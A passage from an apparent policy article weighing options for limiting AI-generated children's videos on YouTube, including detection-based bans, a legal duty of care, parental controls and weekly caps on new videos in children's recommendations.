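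The test depends on accurate detection. If YouTube relied on creators to declare their use of AI, a ban would remove the honest ones first and leave the others. The case for a ban gets stronger as YouTube's own detection improves.

Other rules would not depend on whether a video was made with AI. Fairplay also supports a legal "duty of care", which would require companies to consider children's interests when designing their products. YouTube could refuse unsafe or false content for young children whoever made it, and a parental switch would leave the choice to families. Another option is to limit how many new videos a channel can add to children's recommendations each week. PBS Kids tests unfinished material with children and changes whatever confuses them, which nobody can do for 50 videos a day. A weekly limit would hardly affect a studio that works this way, whether or not it uses AI,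 but it would stop a channel from flooding children's recommendations.
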